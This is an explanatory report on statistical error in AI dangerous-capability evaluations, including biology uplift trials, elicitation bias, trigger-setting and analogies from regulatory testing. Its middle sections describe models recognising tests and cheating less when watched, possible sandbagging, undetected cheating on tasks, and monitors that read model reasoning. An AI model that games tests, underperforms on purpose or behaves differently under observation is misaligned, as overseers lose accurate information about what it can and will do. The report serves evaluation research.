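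The success rate on the first attempt was three times as high with AI, but if the AI had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least that large about one time in four. With one success in the control group, all five AI users would have had to succeed for the result to be significant. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for significance and argue that such trials should focus on recording in detail how people use the AI and where they get stuck. Those records can show how a model helps, but a developer can rule out a dangerous amount of help only if the interval around the estimate is narrow enough.

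The largest trial so far, run by the nonprofit Active Site, is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group (77 people) could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other group (76 people) had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction in 39 four-hour sessions. The main outcome was how many completed three tasks that together model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

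Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, and so did five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given the trial 90% power. Using the control group's actual rate, they calculated that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and 73% power to detect a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial would have missed that increase nearly two times in three. Detecting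 it 95% of the time would take about 470 people per group, six times as many as each group had.

"No significant difference" here is equivalent to a reading below the critical level. The trial did not detect an effect, but it could have missed one large enough to matter.

The trial did still rule out very large effects. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from roughly −10 to +7 percentage points. A developer whose threshold was a 20-point rise in novices' success could therefore conclude that the models of mid-2025 were below it, at least under the trial's conditions. The same result would not rule out a doubling of the success rate, because success was so rare that a doubling amounts to only a few points. Developers therefore need to specify in their frameworks whether a threshold is a rise in percentage points or a relative increase.

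The result also ruled out what most specialists had expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result beforehand. Their median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, a group of 77 participants would almost never have produced as few as four successes. After learning the result, the respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

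Other measurements from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger, 79.7% against 62.5%, and significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the staff tracked, but these steps are clustered, like questions about one passage, because somebody who gets stuck early on a task also fails its later steps. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they had planned.

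The effect of AI is much clearer in desk-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of novices working at computers, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (interval 2.63 to 6.87). UK AISI found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus (interval 2.8 to 7.9). An effect that large in the laboratory would be hard to reconcile with the Active Site result, so random error alone probably doesn't explain the difference between desk and laboratory results.

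Mistakes by the models may explain part of the gap. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reports on the conversations and notebooks from the trial. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the DNA task, 27 used the wrong pieces of DNA and four more used the wrong method. The models had often given incorrect advice. Of the other 29, who had a workable plan, 12 succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect a new trial could find more uplift. UK AISI also refers to internal studies in which novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but it has not released the figures.

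Repeating the trial for each new model would be slow and expensive. The trial cost $1.9 million, and four frontier models came out while it was running, according to METR (2026), which had a researcher on the trial. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests used for each release can be trusted.

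## Which errors in evaluation scores do not average out?

Repeated measurements average out random error but not bias, which pushes every result in the same direction. If a chemist's method dissolves only 80% of the lead in each sample, the results will be about a fifth too low, however many samples the chemist tests. Chemists can check for this kind of bias by adding a known amount of lead to a sample and measuring how much of it the instrument detects. AI developers have no known amount of dangerous capability to add to a model, so they have to look for biases in their tests by other means.

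### Better methods find more ability

Weak elicitation can produce a very large bias. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on a type of software flaw called a buffer overflow. In the first test, the model exploited 5% of the flaws. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model a new scaffold (the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its work), and it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. The standard error of the first score would not have reflected this bias, because it measures only how much the score would vary with different questions or another run using the same tools.

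Newer models may depend less on their scaffolds. Barnett and Thiergart thought this could happen if developers trained models specifically for such work, though they called the prediction very uncertain. Some support came in January 2026, when METR enlarged its set of software tasks and changed the software that ran the tests (METR, 2026). The new software accounted for only a fairly small share of the changes in models' results. But switching between two competent set-ups doesn't show how much more capability a better one would reveal.

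A model that completes a task has the ability, but if it fails, testers know only that the methods they tried did not bring the ability out. Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to tell whether better methods exist. Weak elicitation therefore causes testers to miss abilities that the model has. The gap between what testers measured and what the model can do may also widen after release, because users have months to find better methods, while the developer's testers may have had only days or weeks.

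### A ten-point underestimate

The developer in the earlier example had a threshold at a score of 60%, and it lowered its trigger so that it would miss only 5% of models at the threshold. If weak elicitation takes 10 points off every score, those models will average 50% in testing. The miss rate is then approximately

miss rate at the threshold = Φ(b / standard error − z)

where b is the underestimate in points and z is 1.645, the number of standard errors in the guard band. With no bias, the formula gives the intended 5%.

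| Questions | Trigger | Misses if scores are 5 points too low | Misses if scores are 10 points too low | Trigger that would restore 5% misses after a 10-point underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 27% | 65% | 41.8% |
| 1,000 | 57.5% | 94% | nearly all | 47.4% |

*For models exactly at the threshold and independent questions, using the standard error at each score.*

The longer test does much worse. Its small standard error led the developer to put the trigger close to 60%, and it also keeps the scores close to the wrong average. A model that scored 50% on the longer test would have a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 53%, which seems to rule out 60%, so the extra data makes the developer more confident in a wrong answer. The test with 100 clustered questions would miss only about one in six of the same models. Its large standard error led the developer to lower the trigger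 to 36%, and that guard band happens to be wide enough to cover the bias.

To allow for the bias deliberately, the developer has to subtract it as well:

trigger = threshold − b − z × standard error

Adding questions shrinks only the last term, so the guard band can never be narrower than b. If the allowance is unnecessary, the wider band produces more false alarms. If the testers had brought out everything the model could do, a model with a true score of 50% would set off the 1,000-question trigger at 47.4% about 95% of the time. The developer also has to choose a value for b and cannot get it from the test scores alone.

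### Models that recognise a test

Unlike lead in a chemist's sample, a language model can read the test it is taking, so it may work out that it is being tested and behave differently. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

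A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. In both settings, a model met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was looking for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated aim was correct or wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the aim wrongly.

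So the tests made these models look less safe than they were in use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that found the opposite for one of Anthropic's models. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises will make it look more honest than it is. A developer that knows only that its model recognises tests therefore can't tell whether the results make the model look safer or less safe than it is.

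Both studies examine how models behave, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a model can do. A model might recognise a test of dangerous abilities and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would cause evaluators to miss crossed thresholds, and the bias could grow as models improve, because recognising the test and failing it convincingly both take some skill. A correction measured on last year's model might then be too small for this year's.

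METR checked for sandbagging when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system's review of the model's written reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also found many cases of cheating, so it could catch at least some misconduct that showed up in the reasoning, but it would not catch a model that held back without writing about it. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) also reports a warning from UK AISI that monitoring is developing too slowly compared with the models.

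### Tests that become too easy

When models pass nearly every task in a test, the test is saturated, and its scores no longer separate a strong model from a much stronger one. METR's main measure of ability on software tasks, the 50% time horizon, has come close to saturation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

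In January 2026, METR expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that last eight hours or more, up from 14, but the larger set was soon too easy as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR described the result as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks."

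The many short tasks could not make up for the lack of long ones. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the 82 tasks that take a person less than four minutes, which gives almost no information about where its limit lies. The information a task provides is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing, so a task is most informative when that chance is 50%. By that formula, the 82 short tasks together provide about as much information as six tasks that the model has a 50% chance of passing.

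Rerunning the long tasks reduces the error only a little. METR runs every task six times, but on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model passed about a third of them every time and failed another third every time, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If a set of five tasks followed that pattern, with even odds of passing each task in the remaining third, the standard error of the success rate would be 22 points for a single run. Repeated runs could reduce it to no lower than about 18 points, because the rest of the error comes from having only five tasks.

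Saturation also removes a common argument for releasing a model. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes Lawrence Chan of METR as saying that AI companies implicitly rely on low scores to show that models are safe. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview was scoring 75% on its test of finding errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. A developer can no longer use a score like that to show that a model is safe, although the score doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

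The direction of the error depends on how the developer responds to a score at the top of the scale. If it treats every model that scores there as dangerous, it will have false alarms. If it assumes that a model with the same score as the last one is no more capable, it may miss a large increase in ability. It can also use other evidence, such as Anthropic's survey of its own staff for Claude Opus 4.6.

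METR published results from a newer task set in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are still improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with open-ended tasks requiring judgement. The models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

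The new tasks have raised the ceiling, but perhaps not for long. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months. At that rate, the best models' horizon will quadruple in about eight months. Longer tasks are also expensive to prepare, because people have to do them first. Timing two people on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

### No blank

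On a four-option multiple-choice test, the baseline is about 25%, which is what a model that knows nothing would score by guessing. In an uplift trial, the baseline is the result of the group without the model. But a developer needs a different baseline, the score of a harmless model.

The nearest substitute is an earlier model that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. Comparing a new model with it has an advantage over using a fixed threshold, because a bias that lowers both models' scores by 10 points cancels out.

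Comparing two models does not cancel the bias if the bias differs between them, for instance because only the new model recognises the test or because the old scaffold suits the new model badly. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a new kind of ability, such as using a computer, may need its own assessment even in a model that scores lower on the older tests. The main limitation is that the most capable new models usually score higher than their predecessors, so the comparison works best for models behind the frontier, which are less of a concern.

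### No calibration curve

Chemists convert instrument readings into amounts with a calibration curve, which they make by measuring samples of known concentration. AI developers have no such curve for converting test scores into estimates of how much a model would help an attacker.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no proper scale. An extra point on a benchmark may be a trivial improvement or an enormous one, whereas an extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer. Scores can still rank models roughly correctly, but a five-point guard band corresponds to an unknown amount of capability, which may be much smaller near the threshold than elsewhere on the test.

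Time horizons are measured in hours, which are easier to interpret than points, but they have a similar problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trigger set at a tenth of the dangerous horizon would give far less warning if that horizon were 30 minutes than if it were 5 hours.

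The conversion also changes with the type of work. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance software job and a model's success at it, though better-paid jobs presumably take longer. A developer can't assume that a relationship found in one type of work holds in another, and a real attack may require several types.

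METR's time horizon scale is built from the times people take to complete tasks, and those times may be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that random uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. But if all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's trend is therefore more reliable than its individual horizons, but a developer checking a model against a capability threshold needs the individual horizon, because a threshold is a level of capability.

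### Errors that make a model look more dangerous

Some biases cause false alarms instead of misses. If the test questions or their answers were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce answers it could not have worked out. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers try to check for this contamination.

Cheating has the same effect when graders fail to notice it. A model that can honestly solve half the tasks in a test and cheats undetected on a fifth of the others will score 60%. METR uses software and people to look for suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Counting every cheat as a failure can create the opposite error, since the model might have solved the task honestly if there had been no shortcut.

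Tests can also be easier than the work they stand in for. The tasks behind METR's time horizons are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which METR says makes them much "cleaner" than most real work. AI agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. The people timed on these tasks also lack the background knowledge of somebody who does the job every day, so they take longer, which makes the models' time horizons look longer.

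Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam had to estimate the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The direction of the gap is consistent with METR's remarks and with the biology results, in which AI helped novices far more at a desk than in the laboratory.

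An upward bias can hide a downward one. In the cheating example, the extra 10 points would exactly offset a 10-point loss from weak elicitation, and the trigger would seem to work well. Once developers had trained models not to cheat, the trigger would start to miss dangerous ones. That may already be happening. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A developer therefore has to estimate each bias separately.

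### What can limit the bias?

A model may refuse to answer dangerous questions, and a refusal looks like inability if graders mark it wrong. To avoid this, testers can use a version of the model without safety training, which shows what users might get if they found a way round the refusals. This does not improve a poor scaffold or prevent sandbagging.

Outside testers bring different methods and have less to gain from a reassuring result, but they still depend on the developer for access and information. In the GPT-5 evaluation, METR's confidence that its results were not misleading depended partly on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions. Naam complains that when METR studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the company made it redact the most compelling evidence. Testers also have little time. METR's time horizon evaluations take at least one to two weeks, and attackers can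 keep trying for much longer.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that ruling out misuse requires testers to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. They think testers can probably outperform amateurs with few resources, but perhaps not a hostile state. Testers have an advantage if they can work with versions of the model that attackers cannot get. They lose it if somebody steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them, so a developer that relies on this advantage must also be confident in its security.

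Comparing test scores with results from real use can reveal some biases. OpenAI has begun to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found between the two. This comparison works for everyday tasks, because models do many of them and people can check the results. For rare and catastrophic misuse, there is little data from real use to compare with the tests.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, can bring out abilities that prompts and tools miss. It can also counter sandbagging by training the model to give its best answers. Barnett and Thiergart note that this works only where people can supply good examples. Nobody can supply them for an attack method no human has thought of. Fine-tuning may also teach a model something new, in which case the higher score overstates what an ordinary user could get from the model.

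If fine-tuning adds no new ability, the improvement in score gives a minimum value for b, the underestimate. Suppose a model scores 50% on the 1,000-question test and 57% after fine-tuning. The first score was then at least 7 points too low. If the developer uses the ordinary version to test similar models, it should lower the trigger from 57.5% to about 50.5%. If the true underestimate is 10 points, the lowered trigger would still miss about 62% of models at the threshold.

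## How should the costs of a miss and a false alarm set the trigger?

A developer that accepts a 5% miss rate at its capability threshold has made a judgment, perhaps without noticing, about how the cost of a miss compares with the cost of a false alarm. In the earlier example, with a threshold at 70% and a standard error of 3 points, cutting the miss rate from 5% to 1% lowers the trigger from 65.1% to 63%. To choose between these triggers, the developer has to compare the two costs.

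### The cost rule

Suppose that after a test there is a probability P that the model is above the capability threshold. If the developer brings in safeguards, there is a 1 − P chance that this is a false alarm, which costs C_F. If it does nothing, there is a P chance of a miss, which costs C_M. Safeguards have the lower expected cost when (1 − P) × C_F is less than P × C_M, so the developer should act when

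P > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should act when the model is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 5%.

The cost of a miss is the harm that safeguards would have prevented minus the cost of the safeguards, because the developer would bear that cost after a correct alarm too. If safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of harm, C_F is 1 and C_M is 19. If attackers can bypass the safeguards half the time, C_M falls to 9, and the developer should wait until P reaches 10%. Weak safeguards are less worth using early, so a developer with only weak ones needs to improve them or delay the release.

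To apply the rule, the developer has to calculate P from the test score. If the error is normally distributed and the developer had no prior view of the model's capability, P is Φ((score − threshold) / standard error). The trigger is still the threshold minus a guard band of z standard errors, where Φ(z) = C_M / (C_F + C_M).

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Act when P exceeds | z | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
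| 1/19 | 95% | −1.645 | 74.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 70.0% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.84 | 67.5% |
| 19 | 5% | 1.645 | 65.1% |
| 99 | 1% | 2.33 | 63.0% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 60.7% |

*For a threshold at 70%, a standard error of 3 points and no prior leaning.*

The developer needs to know which error is worse, because a trigger of 74.9% makes sense only if a false alarm costs 19 times as much as a miss. A rough estimate of the costs is enough, since raising the cost of a miss from 99 times that of a false alarm to 999 times lowers the trigger by only 2.3 points.

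### What the developer expected before the test

Developers usually have some idea of how a model will score, from its predecessors and from the computing power they used to train it. Suppose a developer expects a true score of about 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A measured score of 70% is then more likely to be a lucky result for a weaker model than an unlucky result for a stronger one. The best estimate of the true score is a weighted average:

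estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × expected score

The weight w is τ² / (τ² + σ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the expectation and σ is the standard error of the test. Here w is 0.74, so a measured 70% becomes an estimate of 67.4%. The remaining uncertainty is σ√w, or 2.6 points.

| Expected score before the test | Trigger if the errors cost the same | Trigger if a miss costs 19 times as much |
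|---|---|---|
| No prior leaning | 70.0% | 65.1% |
| 60% | 73.6% | 67.8% |
| 70% | 70.0% | 64.2% |
| 75% | 68.2% | 62.4% |

*Each expectation has a standard deviation of 5 points.*

Ignoring a correct expectation about a model's true score substantially increases the combined harm from misses and false alarms. Of 1,000 models whose true scores varied in this way around 60%, about 23 would be above the threshold. The next table compares three triggers for those models, counting each miss as equal to 19 false alarms.

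| Trigger | Misses | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70.0% | 6.8 | 27 | 156 |
| 67.8% | 2.7 | 69 | 120 |
| 65.1% | 0.5 | 170 | 179 |

*Calculated from the normal distribution, per 1,000 models.*

The widest guard band results in greater losses than having none. The developer must be right about what scores to expect, though. At a trigger of 67.8%, it would miss 24% of models exactly at the threshold. That matters little if such models are rare, but a great deal if the next generation includes many of them. A company eager to release a model also has a motive to expect a low score, so it should record its expectation before anyone sees the results.

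A single expected score leaves out much of what a developer knows, such as how attackers behave. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose estimating the risk of cyberattacks with Bayesian networks, which link events by probabilities so that new evidence about one event changes the estimates for the others. They want thresholds to be quantitative and to allow for uncertainty, and they apply the method to phishing. A developer could use such a network to estimate P in the cost rule, but somebody would still have to supply the network's probabilities.

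### Drug tests and poppy seeds

US government agencies test staff and job applicants for drugs. Until the late 1990s, a urine sample counted as positive for opiates at 300 nanograms of morphine or codeine per millilitre. The Department of Health and Human Services had chosen this level to catch as many heroin users as possible. But codeine and morphine are also prescription medicines, and poppy seeds can contain both.

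HHS's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (1997) explains why the department was raising the opiate cut-off to 2,000 nanograms. Data from three groups of medical review officers, the doctors who check positive results, showed that they had overturned 87% of the opiate positives. By the cost rule, acting on a result that has a 13% chance of being right makes sense only if a miss costs at least 6.7 times as much as a false alarm. Five of the 22 public comments opposed raising the first-stage cut-off because it would miss some people who misuse prescription drugs. HHS accepted that it would, but judged the risk small compared with the benefit of avoiding so many false positives. It also wanted to cut the cost of testing and reviewing them.

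In these false alarms, the laboratories had correctly found morphine, but morphine was poor evidence of heroin. A more precise instrument would not have helped, because it would have found the poppy-seed morphine just as reliably. Likewise, an AI model can have a true score well above the trigger on a biology test and still be little use to an attacker, if the test covers knowledge that isn't the hard part of building a weapon.

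HHS therefore added a more specific test, for 6-acetylmorphine, which the body makes only from heroin. Laboratories could measure it at 10 nanograms, but it lasts only a few hours in the body. HHS told them to test for it only in samples with more than 2,000 nanograms of morphine, because other samples are unlikely to contain it. In the department's data, that rule would have missed two of the 16 samples that contained 6-acetylmorphine.

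According to HHS's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2025), the department has since raised the cut-off for confirming morphine to 4,000 nanograms, a figure it had rejected in 1997. Heroin's own marker now has a separate first-stage test with a cut-off of 10 nanograms, so laboratories look for it even in samples without a high morphine level.

For fentanyl, which HHS added in 2025, the urine cut-off is only 1 nanogram. This is lower than the opiate cut-offs partly because fentanyl is active in much smaller doses, but HHS based it largely on what laboratories' equipment could do. It had first proposed 0.5 nanograms for the confirmatory test, and several commenters objected that even 1 nanogram was too low for ordinary screening kits. So federal drug-test cut-offs are not always far above the detection limit. The opiate cut-offs are high because many people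 have an innocent reason to test positive.

### Two triggers for drinking water

Studies have linked PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting synthetic chemicals in the large PFAS family, to cancer, liver damage and harm to unborn children. In April 2024, EPA limited each to 4 nanograms per litre of drinking water, although its health goal for both is zero, according to EPA's *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels* (2026).

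The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *EPA Finalizes New Enforceable National Drinking Water Regulation* (2024) that 4 nanograms is also the practical quantitation level, the lowest concentration that laboratories can measure with acceptable precision and accuracy. US limits have to be as close to the health goal as cost and technology allow. In this case measurement quality did help set the limit, but EPA published the health goal separately, so anybody can see that 4 nanograms is the lowest level the agency thought it could enforce and that it does not regard lower amounts as harmless.

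The regulation also sets a lower trigger at half the limit, or 2 nanograms, which affects only how often a water supplier has to test, according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *PFAS Regulatory Thresholds Factsheet* (2025). *EPA Finalizes PFAS Drinking Water Rule* (2024), a summary by the association of state drinking-water regulators (ASDWA), reports that EPA had proposed a third of the limit. Laboratories have to use their actual readings for this trigger, even those below the quantitation level.

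A reading of 2 nanograms is less precise than one at the 4-nanogram limit, but a false alarm at 2 nanograms leads only to more sampling. A false alarm at the limit could lead a town to build a treatment plant it doesn't need. Sampling therefore has the lower trigger because it is less expensive. If the standard deviation of readings at the limit is 0.4 nanograms, a sample exactly at the limit would have to read five standard deviations too low to miss the trigger for more sampling.

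Both limits are still law, and suppliers have to comply by April 26, 2029. In May 2026 EPA proposed letting suppliers apply for two more years to comply, and the comment period closed in July (EPA, *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule*, 2026). A separate proposal would remove the limits on several other PFAS. Neither proposal was final as of November 21 (Jones, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, 2026).

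### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

European rules on residues in food require laboratories to consider both misses and false alarms, usually allowing a 5% risk of each. When the law permits some of a substance, laboratories calculate Currie's critical level and detection limit around the permitted amount. The University of Tartu course calls these the decision limit and the detection capability.

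Suppose the law permits 100 micrograms of a drug per kilogram of meat and the standard deviation is 10. The decision limit is then 116 and the detection capability is 133. Meat that contains exactly 100 micrograms passes 95% of the time, so the farmer gets the benefit of the doubt. But a laboratory could also pass half the samples at 116 micrograms without breaking any rule, so the method protects consumers only if the permitted amount is well below the harmful one. If an AI developer copied this method, it would set its trigger above its capability threshold, and the threshold would need a safety margin.

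When a measurement leaves doubt about a part, manufacturing inspectors usually favor the buyer. The OIML guide (also known as JCGM 106) cites a default guard band of two standard uncertainties. If inspectors have no prior expectation about the part, that width is right when accepting a faulty part is about 43 times as bad as rejecting a good one. In the guide's speed camera example, police fine drivers only when they are 99.9% sure the driver was speeding, which implies that a wrongful fine is 999 times as bad as letting a speeding driver go.

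Inspectors call the risk of accepting a bad part the consumer's risk and the risk of rejecting a good one the producer's risk, after the people who bear them. An AI developer likewise bears most of the cost of a false alarm, in lost sales and delay, while the public bears most of the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm but the developer bears only a tenth of the cost of the miss, the developer would do best with a trigger of 66%, while the best trigger for society as a whole would be 63%.

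### What does a miss cost in AI?

A developer can correct a miss if users can reach the model only through its own service. It may discover the error in the next round of testing and then restrict the model. Harm accumulates until then, so testing twice as often roughly halves the harm from a miss. Some harm will continue after the correction, because users can keep any dangerous instructions they have already received.

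The next test must also be able to find what the last one missed. If the miss was due only to chance, the next test will probably catch the capability. A model exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of being missed by one test and, if the tests are independent, a 0.25% chance of being missed by two. But if weak elicitation caused the miss, a second test using the same methods will probably miss the capability too.

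If the developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can withdraw the copies. Suppose a miss would last six months on the developer's own service, but people would go on using a published model for five years. At the same rate of harm, the miss does ten times as much harm in total. A cost ratio of 19 to 1 between a miss and a false alarm then becomes 190 to 1, and the trigger falls from 65.1% to 62.3%. A miss can also become permanent if a thief copies the weights from the developer's servers before the developer notices it, which is a reason to tighten security at a lower score than other safeguards.

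A miss adds less harm if another company's equally capable model is already available without protection, because attackers can use that one instead. This holds only if the other model is as good for the attacker's purpose, and a company under pressure to release will be tempted to assume that it is.

### What does a false alarm cost?

A false alarm leads to safeguards that can block people who would have done no harm with the model. Safeguards against biological misuse can block a vaccine researcher as well as a terrorist, and those against hacking can block a company testing its own network. A false alarm can also delay a release while staff install the safeguards, and customers may go elsewhere.

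Developers in a race have particular reason to fear delay. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) argue that the advantage of releasing first pushes companies to keep testing short. One obstacle to good testing they list is "motivated reasoning", in which people dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then spend their effort justifying the dismissal. A company that has had several false alarms will find it easier to dismiss the next warning, and may also decide that its capability threshold was too low.

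Such pressure can be strong, as when false alarms in opiate testing led HHS to raise its cut-off nearly sevenfold. HHS had reviewed medical evidence on individual results before making the change. AI developers can rarely get equivalent evidence, because if a developer adds safeguards and no attack follows, the alarm may have been false or the safeguards may have worked.

The cost of a false alarm also depends on the response. A filter on a narrow set of virology questions inconveniences few people, while halting a release affects every customer. If a miss costs 1,000 units and a false alarm costs 10 with a filter or 250 with a halt, the cost rule gives a trigger of 63% for the filter and 67.5% for the halt. The trigger for the halt should be somewhat higher in practice, because a filter that is already running would prevent part of the harm. Drinking water is handled in a similar way, with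 doubtful readings leading to more tests and only high ones requiring expensive treatment.

### How much time does a margin buy?

A developer tests its models at intervals, so a guard band may also have to cover the progress they make before the next test. In November 2026, METR's report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time of AI time horizons at about 3.6 months. If progress continues at that rate,

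months gained = 3.6 × log₂(threshold / trigger)

A trigger at two-thirds of the threshold, a factor of 1.5, gives about two months' warning. A factor of 2 gives 3.6 months and a factor of 10 gives a year. A developer that tested every six months would need a factor of about 3.2 to cover the gap between tests, and more to allow time to build safeguards.

The two-month figure holds only if the developer knows the model's true time horizon. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 66 hours. That limit is 5.5 times the estimate, a gap equal to almost nine months of progress. If the dangerous level were 18 hours, the developer could not rule out that the model had already passed it, even though an estimate of 12 leaves a nominal margin of 1.5. The developer therefore has to add a margin for measurement error to the margin for progress.

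METR's figure comes largely from software tasks, and dangerous abilities in biology may grow faster or slower. The formula also doesn't work for test scores. A rise from 45% to 67.5% is the same 1.5-fold increase, but nobody can say how many months it takes without knowing how scores on that test have risen.

### How late might a warning come?

Bova, Di Stefano and Han built a mathematical model of this delay. They place danger on a single scale and assume each test can reveal one level of it. A test never reveals a level the AI system has not reached, so there are no false alarms, but it may miss a level the system has reached. The developer's estimate is the highest level any test reveals, so it can be too low but never too high.

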